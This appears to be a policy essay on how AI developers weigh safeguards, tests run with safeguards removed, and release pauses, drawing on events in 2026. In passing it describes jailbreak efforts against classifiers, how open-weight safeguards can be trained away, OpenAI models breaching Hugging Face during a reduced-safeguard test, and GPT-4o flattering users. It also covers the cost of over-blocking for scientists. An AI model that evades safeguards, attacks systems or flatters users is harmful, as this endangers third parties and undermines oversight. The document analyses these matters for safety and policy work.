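In September, Anthropic also reduced interventions by its cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool, by about 60% per session. Some of the reduction came from permitting more work rather than from a more accurate classifier, because Anthropic had decided to let users of the new Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them.

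### Performance, computing and privacy

Anthropic's September launch page gives scores for two versions of one model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic attributed the 5.1-point gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". According to the blog post, the test's 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, mathematical proofs and computational biology, and none are about cybersecurity.

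The gap is three or four tasks. Each score had a standard error of about two points, so if the two results were independent, the 95% range for the gap would run from slightly below zero to almost 11 points. Both versions were tested on the same tasks, so the comparison is probably more precise than that. Anthropic's explanation also makes it likely that the loss was real, but 5.1 points is only a rough estimate of its size. Fable 5.1 should lose less with the newer safeguards.

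The loss from passing tasks to a weaker model is

L = s × (m − w)

where s is the share of tasks passed on, m is the main model's score on those tasks and w is the weaker model's score on them. If a classifier passes on 20% of tasks and the weaker model does 25 points worse on them, the overall score falls by five points. In June about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks switched models partway through, yet it scored only slightly below Mythos 5, according to Digital Applied. Presumably Opus 4.8 could do most of what remained. The same number of false positives costs users more as the best model moves further ahead of the one that replaces it.

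Sometimes no other model takes over when a safeguard intervenes. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a score of zero on every task where this happened. A customer whose software doesn't handle blocks may also lose the whole task.

Classifiers also use computing power. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers for biological weapons made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Understanding AI reports that a newer system introduced earlier in 2026 greatly reduced this cost, so 5% is probably too high for Anthropic's current models.

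Amodei worries that competition could lead companies to remove their classifiers. Removing them saves a company money immediately, and most of the people who might die in an attack are not its customers. Cheaper classifiers make removal less tempting, but they don't help a company whose customers leave because of false positives. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that directs users' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). One founder's account doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic lost.

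Business customers also gave up some privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' abstract reasoning, refused to run its private test because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions. In September, Anthropic exempted eligible business customers from this retention while it built a system to store the data on their own cloud infrastructure.

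### What tests without safeguards cost

Most tests are cheap for a company that earns billions of dollars. Even Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and tests that stop at a written plan cost much less. In Anthropic's earlier trials, participants had up to two days to plan how they would obtain a biological weapon. Some had a version of Claude without safeguards and others had only the internet, and biodefense experts graded their plans.

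Anthropic's biology trials of Mythos 5.2 had 32 participants. If each worked the full 16 hours at an assumed rate of $200 an hour, their time would have cost about $100,000. Paying the experts who designed the tests and graded the reports would add to that.

Delay can cost far more than the test. If a new model would earn $20 million a week, waiting one week for a result costs 200 times as much as paying those participants. The developer can avoid the delay by testing an earlier snapshot while it finishes training the model. But then the tested model differs slightly from the one it will release, and somebody has to judge whether the differences matter.

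The company also has to build and protect a helpful-only model. A thief who stole this model's weights instead of the regular model's would avoid only the work of removing refusals. Unauthorized use may be the greater danger, because someone who steals a tester's password could ask the model for dangerous help without stealing any files or knowing how to retrain a model. Each outside group that receives access adds more passwords to protect.

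The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines, recording every request and closing the accounts when the test ends. These precautions make outside testing slower, and recording requests may expose the testers' private questions to the developer.

Publishing the results can also help attackers choose a target. In August, Anthropic defended its biology blocks by explaining that Fable 5 could give a malicious person "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". If it had kept that finding secret, biologists could not have judged whether the restrictions were justified.

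Finally, a test can do the kind of damage it is supposed to help prevent. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards for a test, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Biology researchers can often reduce this danger by using a harmless virus, as Active Site did. A realistic hacking test is harder to make harmless because the model needs something to attack, and the test is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

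### What the caution bought

In April, Anthropic gave its earlier Mythos model only to selected defenders because of the model's hacking ability. Two months later, the company offered the public a model with similar skills. In more than 95% of sessions, no classifier triggered and users got essentially the same performance as from Mythos 5. A programmer or financial analyst who rarely triggered the classifiers benefited from the wide safety margin, because it allowed Anthropic to release the model to the public sooner.

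In testing, the safeguards also kept Fable 5 from making any progress in Anthropic's hacking evaluations, although nobody was trying to evade them. Outside testers in a program that paid for jailbreaks spent over 1,000 hours trying to get past the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results suggest that attackers would have had much more trouble with Fable 5 than with an unprotected model of the same ability, but they don't show how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

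Most of the benefit went to users in other fields and to people an attack might have harmed, while biologists, chemists and security workers bore much of the burden. Researchers outside the United States were worse off than their American colleagues. In September, only American organizations could get the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

Nobody has measured how much research these restrictions prevented. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers research projects up to $50,000 in credits but keeps biologists and chemists on its weaker Opus models. Anthropic's own results suggest the loss could be substantial. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers also sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5.

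The tenfold figure and the preference for Mythos's hypotheses both come from the company selling the model. The figure probably overstates what other laboratories lost, because they could still use Opus for some of the same work. The preference is a fairer comparison, but it doesn't show how much better the hypotheses were or how many would have led to a treatment.

Counting blocked requests would also miss a scientist who tried Fable 5 once, got no help and never asked again. It would miss projects that nobody started because the model they needed was unavailable, and the hours that security teams lost during attacks. A developer estimating the cost of a precaution, C in the break-even formula, is therefore likely to leave out some of the largest losses.

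If more qualified laboratories applied for access to Mythos than Anthropic could accept, it could choose among them by lottery. It could then measure part of the loss by comparing how many experiments the laboratories with and without access completed, and how many of their drug candidates worked in laboratory tests. A year might be long enough to see a difference in early research, but finding out whether patients had missed a useful drug would take much longer.

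## How the results should change a release decision

A company that finds dangerous abilities in a model tested with its safeguards off can release the model with extra safeguards, give a less restricted version only to people it has vetted, wait until its safeguards improve, or not release the model at all. Companies have tried all of these, though they have usually held models back for months rather than permanently.

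### Adding safeguards before the danger is established

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons than it had used on any earlier model. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make such a weapon, though it had not established this. It described the safeguards as precautionary and provisional. In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the model as High capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

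Both companies risked either restricting a harmless model or acting too late on a dangerous one. A company can loosen the safeguards if the model turns out to be harmless, though users will have lost some useful answers in the meantime. But if the model is dangerous and the company waits for proof, people may misuse it before the proof arrives.

A company has less reason to find out whether a model needs certain safeguards if it has already added them. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are in place.

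When Anthropic was uncertain about biology, it acted as if its models had crossed the CB-1 threshold. It hasn't applied the same presumption to every risk. In a test of running an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy for models and its targets were simulated people. A pandemic could do far more damage than an influence campaign, which may justify the difference.

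### Two versions of one model

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 and made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Later testing showed it had good reason to worry about hacking, as Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

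By June, Anthropic considered its classifiers good enough to offer Fable 5 to the public alongside the less restricted Mythos 5. It did not require the classifiers to be unbreakable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company says preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aimed to make finding and using one so slow and costly that it could detect and stop the attacker before anyone used the jailbreak at scale.

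A company with two versions of a model can make two release decisions from one test result. Public access depends mainly on how well the classifiers work, while access for vetted users depends on how well the company checks who they are and what they do with the model.

Anthropic also planned to loosen the safeguards separately for each field. Security teams would get a model without the cyber safeguards, while biologists would get one without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Someone who stole a biologist's password would then get little extra help with hacking.

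Users at a vetted organization can still misuse the model or lose their accounts to someone who will. Suppose a company approves 200 organizations with 50 users each, and each user has a one in 100,000 chance per year of doing either. The company should expect one such case every ten years. With 2,000 organizations of the same size, it should expect one a year. By November, Anthropic had expanded its verification programs for both life sciences and cybersecurity, so its account monitoring now matters more than it did in April.

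A company can also offer a dangerous ability through a narrower product. For example, all of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers get some of the benefit of the model's hacking skill without being able to ask the less restricted model for whatever they like. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an attacker could still scan someone else's code for flaws to exploit.

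### Waiting for better classifiers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause, which came after the release of Fable 5.2 on November 9, delayed some launches.

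A classifier that was good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if it catches the same share of attacks. If a failure of the new model's safeguards would do twice as much harm, the chance of failure has to fall by half to keep the expected harm the same.

Amodei announced a separate training delay in the same essay, and Johnson's article conflates it with the pause on releases. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Unlike the pause on releases, which concerns models that people might misuse now, the training delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet.

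The value of a delay depends on how quickly the safeguards improve. In the earlier worked example, a failure would do $10 billion of harm on average. If each week of delay costs the company and its users $20 million, another week is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of failure by more than 0.2 percentage points.

| Result of an eight-week delay | Cost | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure falls from 3% to 1% | $160 million | $200 million |
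| Chance of failure falls from 3% to 2% | $160 million | $100 million |
| Chance falls from 3% to 1%, but other models would supply four fifths of the harm anyway | $160 million | $40 million |

Only the first delay does more good than harm. The company should also stop waiting once progress slows, because each extra week then brings less benefit for the same harm.

Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The reassignments make it more likely that delaying the release will lower the risk.

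Outsiders will find it hard to tell when the pause should end. The explanation Johnson quotes includes no test the classifiers must pass or score they must reach. If Anthropic resumes releases in February, readers will want to know whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered its standard. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the classifiers' miss rates from before and after the pause.

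### Holding a model back entirely

OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 over fears of misuse, then published it that November. Mythos Preview is the closest recent example. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. About two months passed between the limited release in April and the public release of Fable 5 in June, so Amodei was presumably counting from an earlier date.

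In both cases the company eventually released a model with the abilities it had worried about. Holding back a model indefinitely makes the most sense if no safeguard is likely to work, for example because one answer would be enough to cause a disaster.

Keeping a model from the public still leaves some risks. A thief can steal the weights, and the company's own staff may still use the model. Amodei says Anthropic went further than a release pause in one case, delaying full internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

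### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these options disappear once a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters that came with it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. With enough further training, they can also undo any safeguard inside the model. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models modified to remove safeguards.

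The company also can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, its hosted model, that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Publishing a model's weights lets attackers get most of the capabilities that its safeguards would otherwise block, so the company should base its release decision on the test without safeguards.

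If that test shows dangerous abilities, a developer that still wants to publish the weights can try to train a model without the dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out training data on a whole field of science or engineering can produce safeguards that are harder to undo, while filtering out a niche topic often doesn't. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. The developer would then have to test the filtered model again with its refusals removed and with extra training in the missing subject.

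Another option is to host the model first and publish its weights later. While the model is hosted, the developer can watch for dangerous uses it hadn't expected and can still withdraw the model. This only helps if the developer is willing to cancel the open release after seeing something worrying.

Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on hosted models can keep an ability from attackers. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that gap held, open models would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. The restrictions on Mythos would still have given defenders several months to fix software, but they couldn't have kept the ability from attackers permanently.

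### Marginal risk as a release rule

A company can also decide by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because Wallace and colleagues had found that the model added little to the biological abilities already available from open models.

The comparison with OpenAI's o3 is a poor measure of marginal risk, because attackers never had access to o3 without its safeguards. The relevant baseline was the open models attackers could already download.

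The case for using marginal risk is strongest when an equally capable open model already exists. Withholding a second one would barely hinder an attacker, but it would deprive honest users of a model they could run privately and adapt to their own work. Safety researchers would also lose a model to study. They have used open models such as DeepSeek R1 to study near-frontier systems without a company's permission.

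But small increases add up. Suppose two companies each refuse to release a model that would add more than 10 expected deaths a year. Company A releases a model that adds 8, and Company B then releases a better one that adds another 8. Both have followed the rule, but together they have added 16 expected deaths a year, and ten such releases would add 80.

Company A's release also affects whether company B may release its model. If A had held its model back, B's would have added all 16 deaths and failed the rule. A's estimate of 8 therefore leaves out part of the effect of its decision, because releasing its model raised the baseline and so allowed B's to pass.

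Regulators or companies could reduce this problem by fixing the baseline, such as by comparing every model released in 2027 with what was available on January 1. In the example, B would then fail because its model is 16 above the baseline. B could fairly object that A had already caused half of that increase and that blocking B wouldn't undo it. But without a fixed baseline or a limit on the total, the rule never stops the series of increases.

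Small steps are also hard to measure. Even a trial as large as Active Site's could easily miss a real increase, so a company that relies on marginal risk should use the top of the plausible range rather than its best estimate.

Mowshowitz raises a version of this objection about Mythos 5.2, which did modestly better than before on biology tests: "The frog continues to boil." He thinks it unlikely that this improvement made the model dangerous enough to matter. But he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's tests will catch that in advance.

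### What the law requires

The final version of the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is close to what Bowen and colleagues wanted. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the code covers, comparing the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they have set out. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way.

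California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards in response, and how it reviews whether those safeguards are adequate when deciding whether to deploy the model. The company must also publish a summary of its assessment with each new frontier model. All this would be hard to do well without testing the model both with and without safeguards, but the law doesn't prescribe either test.

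SB 53 also limits one argument from marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. A company can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a rival's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced that ban with duties closer to California's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines will reach $1 million for a first violation.

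Neither state law sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, and both depend heavily on what the company writes in its own framework. Many companies wrote one before they had to, and twelve had published a frontier safety policy by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A legal duty to follow the policy makes it harder to ignore an inconvenient test result, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

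The federal government has relied on voluntary access. A Trump administration order told agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) reports that the developer of such a model could then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. That limit is longer than the 18 days SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a developer can decline to take part.

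Anthropic no longer thinks disclosure is enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices but calls for a larger government role. In November, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block commercial releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports giving the government this power. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he expects disputed judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still trust the government more than companies judging their own products.

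### Whether one company's pause helps

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

The November pause on releases can be reconciled with that argument. Anthropic can continue research while it improves its classifiers, so it doesn't have to fall as far behind as it would if it stopped developing models. It also chose this pause for a particular reason, whereas the old promise committed it to pausing in advance. A binding promise can force a company to stop when stopping no longer helps anyone, but a company that decides each time can talk itself out of an expensive pause.

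A release pause protects people more when the company is further ahead of its rivals. Suppose a company waits 12 weeks, and after five weeks a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The pause keeps the capability from attackers for only those five weeks. For the other seven, attackers can use the rival's model, while the first company's customers go without or switch to the rival too. If the rival's model were already available when the pause began, the pause would do almost nothing to limit attackers.

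On this reasoning, a pause by the leading company does the most good. In November, Mowshowitz called Mythos 5.2 the world's most powerful model, so a pause by Anthropic could have been especially effective. A company in fifth place that delays a release mainly reduces the chance that its own model is the one misused.

A short delay can still have lasting effects if defenders use it. Organizations with early access to Mythos Preview had about two months to find and repair flaws in important software before the public got Fable 5. Once users install a repair, attackers can't exploit that flaw with any company's model. A short delay helps less in biology, because researchers can rarely develop and distribute a vaccine in a few weeks.

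Amodei thinks one company's restraint also changes what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few of them do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

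If he is right, a pause could reduce risk even after rivals catch up, because they would release their models with better safeguards. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting. The evidence would be stronger if another leading company now delayed a release because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, or published how well they work.

Amodei acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts that the influence is worth the acceleration. He replies that Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, so getting rivals to copy them doesn't make up for encouraging them to race. He also points out that a company can influence others from second place, as Amodei concedes.

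Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, according to Nolan. We can't measure what a pause costs from one morning's share price, especially as the essay contained a lot of other news. But the rise weakens the argument that shareholders will automatically punish any company that slows down.

The AI Futures Project's model predicts that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the real effect is slightly larger. The prediction is about when AI develops these capabilities, so it doesn't apply to the pause on releases, which can keep a finished model from attackers for as long as the pause lasts.

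The same group expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, which would make a company wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the group predicts it would delay AI's ability to fully automate AI research by a median of about two weeks, and its ability to automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

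Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. He thinks it will take many years to make the risks very small, far longer than the American lead would allow without an international agreement.

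Companies could also agree in advance to pause work together. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pause some of its work and notify the other developers, which would pause related work too. They would analyze the danger, take precautions and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. This would remove much of the commercial penalty for finding a problem first, since rivals couldn't use the pause to catch up.

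Alaga and Schuett consider several ways to enforce a pause, from public pressure to a legal requirement. They warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work could violate competition law. The companies would also need to run comparable tests and trust one another's results. A developer that tested its model only with refusals enabled might never discover that a pause was warranted.
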